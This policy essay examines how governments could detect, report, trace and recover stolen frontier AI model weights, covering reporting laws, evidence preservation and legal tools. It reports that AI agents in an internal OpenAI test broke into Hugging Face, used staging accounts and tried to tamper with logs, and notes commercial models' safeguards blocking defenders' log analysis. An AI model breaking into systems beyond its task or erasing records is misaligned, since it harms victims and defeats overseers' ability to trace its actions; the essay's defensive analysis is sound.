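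For each action, a government could write down how quickly it loses value, how much harm a mistake would do, who may start it and on what evidence. If waiting a day would do far more harm than it could prevent, a duty officer should be able to start the action on the first credible report, without a meeting. If the reverse is true, the plan should specify what evidence officials are waiting for and when they will revisit the decision. Senior officials could then spend the first night on the actions for which waiting appears to do about as much harm as it would prevent. These entries would fill some of the gaps in the flowcharts that *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommends.

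The duty officer also needs permission to depart from the plan. For example, the plan may require cutting a connection immediately, even though investigators are tracing the thief through it and expect to reach the staging server within minutes.

Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discusses three proposals involving emergency AI powers that California and Congress produced in one week of November 2026, none of which had become law at the time of the post. It points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in a sentence but leave open what evidence is enough, who can give the order and whether anyone has tested the procedure. A plan for stolen weights could fail in the same way. For example, if nobody has tested the hosting company's emergency number, the duty officer won't know whether anyone answers it at night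 until there is an emergency.

### Temporary versions of drastic actions

Officials can often take a milder action first instead of choosing between a drastic action now and the same action later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes this as "paying a premium to freeze the status quo" while new information comes in.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that permanently seizing the server that may belong to an innocent business has a benefit of 100 if done now or 50 if done tomorrow, and does 400 of harm if it is a mistake. If a day's investigation would cut the chance of error from 0.30 to 0.05, waiting would reduce the expected harm by 100 and the benefit by 50, so the government should wait. Disconnecting the server for 48 hours instead would achieve 90% as much, and a mistake would do only 20 of harm. Waiting a day to disconnect it would reduce the expected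 harm by 5 and the benefit by 45, so the government should disconnect the server tonight and decide about the seizure when it knows more.

A government can take the same approach to other decisions, such as by warning another laboratory privately before saying anything in public, or by asking the victim firm to pause outgoing transfers before considering whether to take control of the company.

A temporary measure can do permanent damage. The supplier in Posner's case filed for bankruptcy two months after the lower court ordered it to keep its distributor. Posner doubted that the order was to blame, but he accepted that judges should count the costs of bankruptcy when an order might cause one. The distributor also had to post a $5 million bond, from which the supplier could claim damages if the order proved wrong. A government could similarly promise to compensate a business whose server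 it disconnects by mistake, which would reduce the business's loss and give officials a reason to be careful.

Temporary measures also tend to last. A 48-hour order can be renewed until it has lasted a month, and by then it may harm an innocent owner almost as much as a seizure would. The order should lapse automatically, and anyone who wants to extend it should have to show what investigators have learned since it began.

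## How soon the government learns of a theft

Officials count the hours after a theft from the moment somebody notices it, and by then the weights may have been gone for weeks. The government may find out even later, because American law mostly lets the victim firm decide whether to report the theft.

### Weeks before anyone notices

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The best public figures on it come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on break-ins that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. The median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities.

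Spies go undetected longer partly because they hide where few companies look. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes intruders who stay on routers and similar network devices, which have little storage and cannot run ordinary security software. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives hidden access to such devices, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

Dwell time is only a rough guide to how long ago the weights were stolen. A thief may need weeks inside the network to find them, or may copy them in the first week and stay to steal the next version. But in 122 days, a thief who started copying on the first day could take nearly two complete copies, even over a link so slow that each copy took about two months.

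The averages cover all kinds of companies, and a frontier developer probably watches its weights more closely than an ordinary company watches its files. A bulk transfer of terabytes might set off an alarm within the hour. But the averages leave out undetected intruders, so they make skilled spies look easier to catch than they are. In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals a leading American model, and Dean expects Washington to find out within a month, which would be fast for espionage.

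The victim is often not the first to know about a theft. According to Mandiant, 52% of victims in 2025 found the first evidence themselves, 34% heard from an outside party and 14% heard from the attacker. In ransomware cases, 44% heard from the attacker, so the first sign of a criminal weight theft could well be a ransom note. A spy service wouldn't announce its theft, and the first people to notice might be intelligence officers watching that service's networks. The government would then have to call the company urgently, and someone there would have to answer.

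A developer could also discover an intruder in its network and still not know days later whether the weights were stolen. Many companies keep activity logs for 90 days, so in at least half of the espionage cases the record of the original entry would have expired before anyone looked for it. Some intruders also delete logs. Mandiant warns that a company in this position may have to assume the worst and disclose it.

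### What the law requires

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

That condition removes most of the law's usefulness after a theft. If a foreign intelligence service runs the model in secret, the developer may never learn that anybody was hurt, so the 15 days may never begin. The law also sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but only if they already qualify as critical safety incidents. A weight theft therefore doesn't trigger that deadline until somebody has died or been injured, even if others are in imminent danger.

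Even if a report arrived, it would give officials little information. California's form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The state can choose to pass the report to the federal government, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security.

Other states have copied the gap. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in identical terms (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, not theft by a person. From January 2027, New York's amended law shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but the deadline doesn't apply if the company isn't required to report the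 theft.

Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should require reports of the most serious events, including model theft, even when nobody has been harmed. They were writing about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that agents running on its models had carried it out during an internal test. OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to reveal this.

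The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already requires developers that sign it to report the exfiltration of model weights. They must send a first report to the European AI Office within five days of becoming aware of the incident. An American company that has signed might therefore have to tell the European AI Office about a theft that it could lawfully keep from the US government. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to share confidential reports with other countries, but only with those that have signed confidentiality agreements. Negotiating an agreement during an emergency would take too long.

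The federal rule that would matter most is not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires covered organisations to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours, but these duties begin only when CISA's rule takes effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing the rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the White House was still reviewing it. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, though others may do so voluntarily.

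A theft that injures no one could still be reportable under the 2022 act, which counts a substantial loss of confidentiality. It is less certain that the rule will cover AI developers, because CISA has not released the final draft. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 client note from the law firm Wiley, lists the rule's scope, triggers and deadlines among the points on which companies could still lobby.

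Federal contractors may face a separate 72-hour rule covering "controlled unclassified information", meaning sensitive government information that is not secret. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) described the rule in October as close to completion. A developer's own weights would probably not count as such information, so the rule might apply only if the thief also reached government files.

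Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, publicly traded companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An incident can be material even if it has caused no harm, and the theft of a developer's best model would very likely qualify. The disclosure is public, so the thief can read it too. But the attorney general can delay it for reasons of national security or public safety, which gives the company a reason to call the Justice Department first.

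| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | When the clock starts | Is theft alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Company discovers the incident | No, somebody must die or suffer injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State financial regulator | 72 hours | Company determines that an incident occurred | No, same test |
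| EU code of practice, signatories only | European AI Office | 5 days | Company becomes aware | Yes |
| US critical-infrastructure rule, not yet in force | CISA | 72 hours | Company reasonably believes an incident occurred | Probably, if the rule covers the developer |
| SEC rule, listed companies only | The public | 4 business days | Company decides the incident is material | Yes, if material |

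The event that starts the reporting clock can matter more than the number of hours allowed. If the clock starts only when a company confirms a theft, a company that finds an intruder on Monday but cannot confirm until the following Monday that weights were taken uses a week before the deadline starts to run. A "reasonable belief" test starts the clock earlier and gives the company less reason to postpone a firm conclusion.

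Congress had not closed these gaps by the autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted 11 AI bills that had passed committee by mid-September, none of which had reached the House floor. One measure would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, describes a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If such a law removed the state reporting duties without replacing them, officials would lose even the late and thin reports that those duties provide.

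### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its opening section promises to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the order does not require anyone to report a theft. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this framework authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

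Two other parts of the order have limited relevance to theft. One sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, run with companies that volunteer, to find and fix software flaws. The other tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That would cover a thief who used AI to hack in and steal weights, but not an employee who carried them out on a disk.

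The framework could still save time after a theft. A participating developer would already know people at the NSA and CISA, and those agencies would know roughly what the stolen model could do. This depends on who joins, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline or if the government defines covered models too narrowly. The 30 days also come shortly before release, and a thief might take the model months earlier, before any official had seen it.

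The research service also warns that the framework would gather sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems, giving spies a new target. Theft reports carry the same risk, because a report that describes exactly how someone got to the weights would be very useful to the next thief.

### Proposals for a faster first call

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency of an incident immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. Where appropriate, the agency would then coordinate emergency containment. Later it would investigate the cause and could order developers to improve their security. Ortega borrows the design from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also require reports of near misses.

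Under one proposal, a developer preparing to release a system would first write a "national security case", a structured argument that public use of the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident. The case would probably rely on the model's refusals and the company's monitoring, and a thief could evade both. A weight theft would therefore be reportable at once, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

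Ortega concentrates on systems already in public use. But the model most worth stealing may be one the developer has held back, as Anthropic held back Mythos, and nobody would have written a case for it. Ortega accepts that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too, and doing so seems essential for dealing with weight theft.

The agency's coordinating role also must not delay cutting the outgoing link. The developer should cut the link before phoning the agency, or have two people split the tasks and do them at the same time.

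A deadline achieves little if nobody has practised meeting it. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommend that:

- AI companies and experts help CISA update its incident response playbooks.
- Government, companies and nonprofits regularly hold tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a simulated emergency.
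- The government set up a way to review incidents afterwards and learn from them.
- The United States discuss good practice for responding to AI incidents with other countries, including adversaries.

They also want AI companies to join a national centre for sharing threat information. Talking to adversaries is the hardest of these measures to imagine after a weight theft, because the adversary may be the thief. It might still help if the thief were a criminal group that both governments wanted to stop.

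Egan and her co-authors expect voluntary information sharing to prove insufficient as companies have more to lose from openness, and they want officials to plan for mandatory sharing in case it does. Weight theft could well be one of the first cases where voluntary sharing fails, because a company that reports a theft risks losing customers and investors and might worry that the government will take over its operations. It could easily persuade itself to spend another week confirming the theft before reporting it.

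Drills would expose problems that no statute can fix. The engineer on the night shift may not know whether they can phone the government without asking a lawyer, and the official who answers may not know what a weights file is. A developer also shouldn't have to work out during a theft whether to call the FBI, CISA or the NSA first. A single staffed phone line would be a cheap remedy, if the people on it could bring in the other agencies. The government should also be able to use the line to reach a named person on call at each developer, because it may spot the theft first.

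### The case against very short deadlines

Companies have objected most forcefully to the critical-infrastructure rule. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), another note from Wiley, they warned that CISA's definition of an incident would flood the agency with low-impact reports. They also complained that the rule wasn't coordinated enough with other reporting duties and would collect sensitive information from attack victims.

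Because there are so few frontier developers, a flood of reports is much less of a danger for stolen weights than for a rule that CISA estimated in 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations. If five developers each raised one false alarm a month, the government would get 60 a year, or about one every six days, which a duty officer can handle.

The number of calls would rise quickly if the law required one for every suspicious event. Mandiant now advises companies to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent, because intruders often pass their access to a second, more dangerous group. The median time before the second group gets in fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The advice is sensible for a security team, but these alerts would be a bad trigger for a legal duty to report because a large company sees them all the time. A better trigger would be evidence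 that someone had reached the systems that hold the weights without permission, or that a large amount of data had left those systems without explanation.

If officials respond to the first notice with a preservation order and a few phone calls, a false alarm wastes only an evening of some people's time. But if a notice automatically leads to a public warning or an accusation, companies will have good reason to delay reporting until they are certain, which would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

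Critics are also right that a report written within 24 hours will contain little, since in the first hours a company may know only that something has gone badly wrong. But officials can begin without a full account. It would help them to know which model is at risk, whether data is still leaving and where it is going, and whether the thief has the decryption key. Even "we don't know yet" is a useful answer to that last question. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report once the company has dealt with the incident, or when officials ask for it. California's law already lets a developer amend its report as it learns more.

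That arrangement also addresses most of the worry that reporting will distract the people fighting the intruder. A lawyer or manager can make a five-minute call while the engineers carry on. The greater burden comes afterwards, when several agencies call back with questions. CISA's new reporting form, which Mascellino describes, has more detailed questions than the old one and uses the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The answers should help analysts connect one attack with another, but most can wait until the company has removed the intruder. The law could put one agency in charge of collecting the answers and passing them on.

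Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reporting for a few of the most severe incidents and allow more time for many others. This seems right. Model theft belongs in the first group even when the company is unsure a theft occurred, because a false alarm does so little harm.

Another objection is that, given the dwell times, a shorter deadline seems to save too little time to justify a new law. If a spy is discovered after 122 days in the network, the government would learn of it by day 125 under a 72-hour deadline and by day 123 under a 24-hour deadline.

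A careful spy who thinks the theft has gone unnoticed has no reason to hurry. Once the company starts disconnecting servers and resetting passwords, the thief can tell that somebody has noticed, and may wipe the staging server or move the copy elsewhere. If no data is leaving, the company may therefore do better to call the government before it begins any clean-up that the intruder can see. It should telephone, in case the intruder is reading its email.

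## Preserving evidence and tracing the copy

Once the government knows about a theft, its first useful job is usually to prevent the loss of records held by the victim firm and by the companies whose machines the stolen data passed through. Investigators need these records to trace the copy, and occasionally they can reach it before the thief moves it again.

### What disappears first

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) is still the standard advice on what to collect first. It ranks a computer's contents by how quickly they vanish, starting with the processor's registers and cache, then main memory and the lists of running programs and network connections, then temporary files, the disk, logs kept on other machines, and finally archives. Investigators should collect evidence in that order, and should put collection before analysis if they have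 to choose.

Main memory is among the first things to copy because its contents are lost when the computer loses power. It may hold a program that the intruder never saved to disk, the address that program was contacting, and the key the intruder used to encrypt the stolen files before sending them. Without that key, investigators might find a large encrypted file on a server abroad and be unable to tell whether it contains the weights.

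The list works only if whoever controls the computer wants to keep the evidence. A thief who rents a staging server can erase its disk with one command, or stop paying, after which the hosting company gives the space to somebody else. The data could be gone before anyone restarts a machine at the victim firm. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the intruder worked through a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (temporary, isolated computers), according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

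Network operators also keep flow records showing which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much, but not what the data was. These records are so numerous that operators often delete them within days or weeks and may record only a sample, such as one packet in every thousand. A theft this big would still show up in a sample. Sending 2 terabytes takes about 1.3 billion packets of 1,500 bytes, so a one-in-a-thousand sample would catch about 1.3 million of them, enough to estimate the total to within a fraction of a per cent.

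Stored logs of sign-ins, commands and file access usually last longest, often for 90 days. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory with the American, Australian, British and New Zealand authorities, recommends keeping them for at least a year. A year of logs would still not cover all of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

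Intruders may also tamper with logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the AI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in tried to do so. A company can reduce this risk by continuously sending its logs to a separate machine where an intruder cannot edit them.

### How a clean-up destroys the record

A company that finds an intruder naturally wants to restart its machines and reinstall everything, but restarting clears the memory and reinstalling overwrites the disk. Brezinski and Killalea tell administrators not to shut a machine down until they have finished collecting evidence, partly because the attacker may have altered the shutdown routine to destroy it. Even unplugging the network cable can set off a program that wipes the machine when it loses its connection. Brezinski and Killalea complained in 2002 that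 reinstalling a system had become much easier while saving evidence had not. Cloud computing has probably widened the gap, because a customer can replace a server in minutes and lose the old one's memory and disk.

The five-nation advisory lists other well-meant mistakes. Contacting the intruder's server, even to see whether it responds, can reveal that somebody has noticed the intrusion. Blocking the server's address achieves little, since the intruder can easily switch to another and the defenders lose sight of what they are doing. Resetting a password early doesn't help much if the intruder has several. The agencies want companies to collect evidence first and then remove the intruder without warning.

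That advice suits an intruder who is lying low, but it is dangerous if the weights are already being transferred out. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards agency's current guidance, tells companies to balance quick recovery against the value of observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly. It warns that deliberate delay can let an attacker gain more access or break into other systems. While a large transfer is running, the company should usually cut the link, even at the risk of triggering a wipe, because preventing the theft matters much more than preserving traces of it.

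Engineers can cut the thief's connection by blocking outgoing traffic at the edge of the network, leaving the machines running while they copy the memory. If they fear this will trigger a wipe, they could first slow the connection drastically for a few minutes, which the thief might mistake for an ordinary fault.

Responders don't have time to copy every server's memory. A server for large AI models may have 2 terabytes of main memory, which takes about 33 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second, and a large developer has thousands of servers. Responders should start with the machines they know the intruder used. Memory copied from a server that was running the model may contain the weights, so it needs as much protection as the model.

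Evidence is also more useful if investigators can prove where it came from. Brezinski and Killalea recommend keeping a written record of who collected each item, when, and who has held it since. They also recommend noting how far each machine's clock is off, because investigators may otherwise fail to match a transfer leaving one server with the same transfer arriving at the next. NIST accepts that companies may skip formal procedures for routine incidents that will never reach a court, but this exception does not cover weight theft.

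### Getting records from American companies

The victim firm can usually hand over its own security records without a court order. Getting records from the next company along the route, such as a hosting firm that rented the thief a server, is harder because federal law restricts what it may reveal about its customers.

The first step is a preservation letter. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2703(f), a communications or cloud provider must take "all necessary steps" to preserve the records and other evidence it holds once a government body asks. The government does not need a judge's approval, so an agent can send the letter within minutes of learning the provider's name. The provider must keep the material for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews the request.

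The letter does not let investigators read anything. For that they need one of the following:

- A subpoena, which a prosecutor can issue through a grand jury without a judge's approval, obtains the customer's name, address, payment details, connection times and network addresses.
- A court order obtains other records about the customer, such as flow records. The government must give a judge specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
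- A warrant obtains the contents of the server, including any stolen files. A judge must find probable cause.

The government can sometimes demand stored files without a warrant, but it normally has to notify the customer, who may be the thief. Under a related provision, the U.S. Code's *Backup preservation*, a subpoena or court order can require a provider to make a backup copy of a customer's files. The provider has two business days to do this, and in that time the thief could move the weights and erase the server.

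Preservation letters have limits too. They cover only data that the provider already has, so investigators must send new ones as the case develops. A court can forbid a provider to tell its customer about a warrant or subpoena, but the law provides no such order for a preservation letter, so a hosting company that caters to criminals might warn the thief.

The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, objects that investigators regularly use these letters to make providers copy tens or hundreds of thousands of private accounts just in case, and that warrants often take much longer than 90 days to follow. It notes that the Constitution already allows the government to seize evidence without a warrant if it has probable cause and somebody is reasonably likely to destroy the evidence while the government applies for one. A letter about a single server that has just received terabytes from an AI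 developer would probably meet that stricter test, but one covering the private email of everyone who worked at the developer probably wouldn't.

If the thief is still active, investigators can also ask for a pen register order, which requires a provider to record the addresses that a server communicates with from then on. A judge must normally approve the order, but in an emergency senior Justice Department officials can authorise the recording first and seek the order within 48 hours. Such emergencies include an immediate threat to national security and an ongoing attack on a protected computer, so a weight theft in progress could well qualify.

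Sometimes investigators can reach a server over the internet but don't know where it is. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed a federal magistrate judge to approve a remote search outside the judge's district if somebody has used technology to conceal the computer's location. Agents can then log in and copy the data. Judges can consider warrant applications by telephone, so an urgent one might take only a few hours, mostly to write the sworn statement connecting the server with the theft.

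### Asking another country

An American warrant has no authority in another country, and ignoring this can cause trouble with that country's government. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview and recorded a password one of them typed. Agents feared that accomplices would delete evidence, so they used the password to copy files from computers in Russia, then got a warrant before reading them. A federal court in Seattle upheld the copying in 2001, partly because the files might have been deleted. Russia's security service later charged one of the agents with hacking. Copying stolen weights from a server in a friendly country without asking might similarly offend a government whose help the investigation needs.

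The usual lawful route is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty whose members include the United States, most of Europe and many other countries. Article 16 requires each member to have a quick way to make someone preserve specified data, for up to 90 days at a time. Article 29 lets one member ask another to use that power. The request must describe the offence, identify the data and explain why it needs preserving. The other country must then keep the data for at least 60 days, so that the requesting country has time to formally ask to see it. Article 35 requires every member to run a contact point around the clock.

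Article 30 helps when the thief has routed the traffic through several countries. If the country that receives the request discovers that a provider in another country carried the traffic, it must quickly disclose enough to identify that provider and the route.

Each country's own law determines whether a judge has to approve the preservation. Getting access to the data takes far longer than preserving it. The committee that oversees the convention found in 2014 that answers to formal requests typically took six to 24 months. A country can also refuse a request if it considers the offence political or thinks helping would harm its sovereignty or security. China and Russia have not joined, so investigators cannot use the convention to demand help from either.

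The speeds in the following table are rough estimates for an urgent case with a cooperative provider, except for the last, which is the committee's figure.

| Step | Does a judge approve it? | Speed | What investigators obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim firm shares its own records | No | Minutes to hours | The first address outside the company |
| US preservation letter | No | Minutes to send, hours to carry out | Nothing yet, but the provider keeps the data |
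| Subpoena | Usually not | Hours to days | Customer's identity, payments and connection times |
| US court order for records | Yes | Days | Flow records and similar data |
| US warrant, including a remote search | Yes | Hours to days | Files on the server |
| Preservation under Article 29 | Depends on the country | Hours to days | Nothing yet, but someone abroad keeps the data |
| Formal request to see data held abroad | Usually | 6 to 24 months | Files and records |

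### What tracing can establish

Tracing begins with the victim's flow records, which give the address that received the data. A public register shows which company controls that address. That company's records may show who rented the server and where it sent the data next, and investigators repeat the process with the next company. A thief who uses five servers in five countries can make this very slow. Investigators should therefore send a preservation request to each company as soon as its name appears, even if they can't read its records for months.

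Even a partial trace can identify the first servers the data reached, so officials know which hosting companies to call that night. Comparing the amount of data that left the victim firm with the size of the model helps show whether the transfer finished, but the thief may have compressed the model first. Brown and colleagues shrank a small language model to about a sixteenth of its size with little loss of performance after some retraining. If a thief could do the same to a 2-terabyte model, a complete copy would be only 125 gigabytes. So 900 gigabytes of outgoing traffic could be 45% of the original file or all of a compressed one. Evidence from computer memory might settle the question by revealing which program prepared the data.

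Tracing can also reveal other victims, because a thief may use the same server to steal from several laboratories. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face break-in. The agents used one account as a relay and staging path and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said it would notify the services' owners directly.

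A trace normally ends at a machine, such as a server rented with a stolen credit card, and investigators still have much more to establish before they can name the responsible state. If a copy surfaces much later, a forensic watermark could show which server the thief stole it from. The watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where the company held that copy. Brown and colleagues tested it only against ordinary further training, not against deliberate removal.

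### Seizing a staging server before the data moves on

A government has a real chance of recovering the only stolen copy if the thief is still storing the weights on a staging server. Thieves use such servers because a direct transfer would reveal the final destination, and some leave the data there until they think it is safe to collect. A more careful thief can forward the data as it arrives, giving the government almost no time to intervene.

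Criminals sometimes store stolen data where a court can easily order its return. In 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit stole data from two hospitals in northern New York and stored it with Wasabi, a cloud storage company in Boston. The hospitals went to court that November to get it back. The gang had ample time before then to make other copies.

A hosting company that receives a preservation letter can snapshot a rented virtual server, copying its disk and memory while the server keeps running. It can then disconnect the server from the internet without switching it off. The letter requires only preservation, so the company would need to rely on its terms of service or a separate legal order to disconnect the server. Most hosting companies' terms let them suspend a customer who stores stolen property.

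Investigators can then compare the server's incoming and outgoing traffic. If 2 terabytes arrived and only a few megabytes left, the server probably holds the only copy outside the victim firm. If 2 terabytes also left, seizing the server yields evidence but does not stop the model from spreading.

A snapshot also leaves another copy of the weights with a hosting company that may have much weaker security than the laboratory. Officials should have the company encrypt the snapshot immediately and give the key only to investigators. They should destroy the snapshot as soon as the courts no longer need it.

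If the victim firm broke into the staging server and deleted the file itself, it would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The server may belong to an innocent business whose account the thief has hijacked, and the break-in could destroy evidence of where else the file went.

### Stopping an insider at the airport

The other good chance of recovering the only copy comes when an employee has carried the weights out but not yet passed them on. Xiaolang Zhang's arrest in July 2018 is a useful precedent, although it involved car designs.

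Zhang was an engineer on Apple's secret self-driving car project. In late April 2018, after paternity leave and a trip to China, he told his supervisor he was resigning and planned to join XMotors, a Chinese electric car company. The supervisor thought Zhang was being evasive and called Apple's security team. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, the team found that his network activity had surged shortly before he resigned, and that cameras had recorded him entering Apple's buildings on a Saturday night during his leave. He admitted taking hardware from a laboratory and transferring files, reportedly about 24 gigabytes, to his wife's laptop.

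Apple examined the laptop in May, and FBI agents searched his home in late June. On 7 July the agents learned that he had bought a last-minute ticket to China, and they arrested him at San Jose airport after he passed through security. Federal agents can arrest someone in a public place without a warrant if they have probable cause to believe the person has committed a felony. Prosecutors filed the charge two days after the arrest.

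The arrest kept Zhang in the country but did not prove that the files had stayed there. He had copied the 24 gigabytes about ten weeks earlier, so he had plenty of time to send them abroad.

Weights are bulkier, so investigators would have a better chance. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would take more than nine days to upload 2 terabytes. Unless the employee has a much faster connection or a second disk, agents who seize the disk the next day should get the only complete copy, and the internet provider's records can help confirm that no other complete copy was uploaded.

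The government has another opportunity at the border, where US customs officers can search a departing traveller's luggage, and often electronic devices, without a warrant. But they need to know whom to look for. If the victim firm spends a week on an internal inquiry before giving the FBI a name, the employee may already have left the country.

### Why stolen money is easier to recover

On 21 February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record at the time. Five days later the FBI blamed North Korea, published a list of addresses connected with the stolen funds, and asked exchanges and other services to block transactions with those addresses. Cryptocurrency transactions appear on public ledgers, so anyone could follow much of the money. In April, Bybit's chief executive reported that about 69% of it was still traceable,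 28% could no longer be traced, and less than 4% had been frozen.

The FBI does much better with bank transfers. Its Recovery Asset Team, which works with banks to stop fraudulent payments, reported freezing $561.6 million of the $848.4 million at stake in its 2024 cases, or 66%. The team counted only cases that reached it in time to attempt a freeze, so the rate for all fraud would be lower.

Freezing stolen money works when a bank or exchange controls it and agrees to hold it. Returning the money then takes it away from the thief. The Bybit thieves moved most of what they stole through services that could not or would not stop them, so tracing it seldom led to recovery. Someone who steals model weights needs no such service to keep using the model, and seizing one copy leaves any others intact. The hosting company that runs the staging server is the closest equivalent to a bank, but it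 can help only until the thief moves the weights elsewhere.

After the Bybit theft, the operator of one of the stolen tokens recovered about $43 million, helped by a built-in eight-hour delay on withdrawals. Bandwidth limits can similarly give an AI developer time to respond, provided that somebody is watching the link.

### Identifying the Hugging Face intruder

In the Hugging Face case, investigators worked out what the intruder had done several days before they knew who it was.

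The break-in ended on 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later. By then the company had used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days. It had also reported the incident to law enforcement but still did not know which AI model had powered the attack.

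Hugging Face first sent the logs to commercial AI models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified them as Anthropic's models. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the exposed credentials in-house. Government investigators and hosting companies would be wise to have a model like this tested and ready before a weight theft.

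*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later technical timeline of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Investigators reconstructed the timeline from logs retrieved from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, then checked those logs against Hugging Face's own. If the agents had wiped that server before investigators retrieved the logs, the company would have understood much less about the attack.

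OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert about its research systems on 19 July, and nobody initially connected it to the break-in at Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents used for staging. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same staging account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

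The companies made the identification by comparing evidence each had collected separately. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines during its clean-up. If it had deleted the files in the staging account without saving copies, the identification might have taken much longer.

Fast reconstructions contain mistakes. Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the campaign lasted and which outside parties were involved, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Officials should check who owns a server before disconnecting it based on a first report.

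Identification was also easier here than it would be after most weight thefts, because the source was an American company that had its own records and called the victim when it found the connection. A foreign intelligence service would not do that, so investigators would have to look for matching evidence at hosting companies and other laboratories the same intruder had attacked.

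## Warning other laboratories, exposed system operators and allies

After a weight theft, another laboratory may unknowingly hold traces of the intruder, as in the Hugging Face case, and it is unlikely to look for them unless someone tells it to.

Different recipients need different warnings, and not all of them need one on the first night. Hospitals, banks and power companies can fix weaknesses in their own systems before somebody uses the stolen model against them, but they have little use for a thief's network address. An allied government can search a server in its territory and help guard copies of the model in its data centres.

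### What another laboratory can look for

A thief who can get into one frontier laboratory has good reason to try the others. The government should give the other laboratories indicators of compromise (technical traces such as addresses and file signatures) so that they can search their own logs. It should also name any supplier through which the thief got in, because rival laboratories may well use the same products. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems through a supplier. If an employee carried the weights out, the other laboratories' security chiefs need to know how the recruiter made contact, because the same person may have approached their staff.
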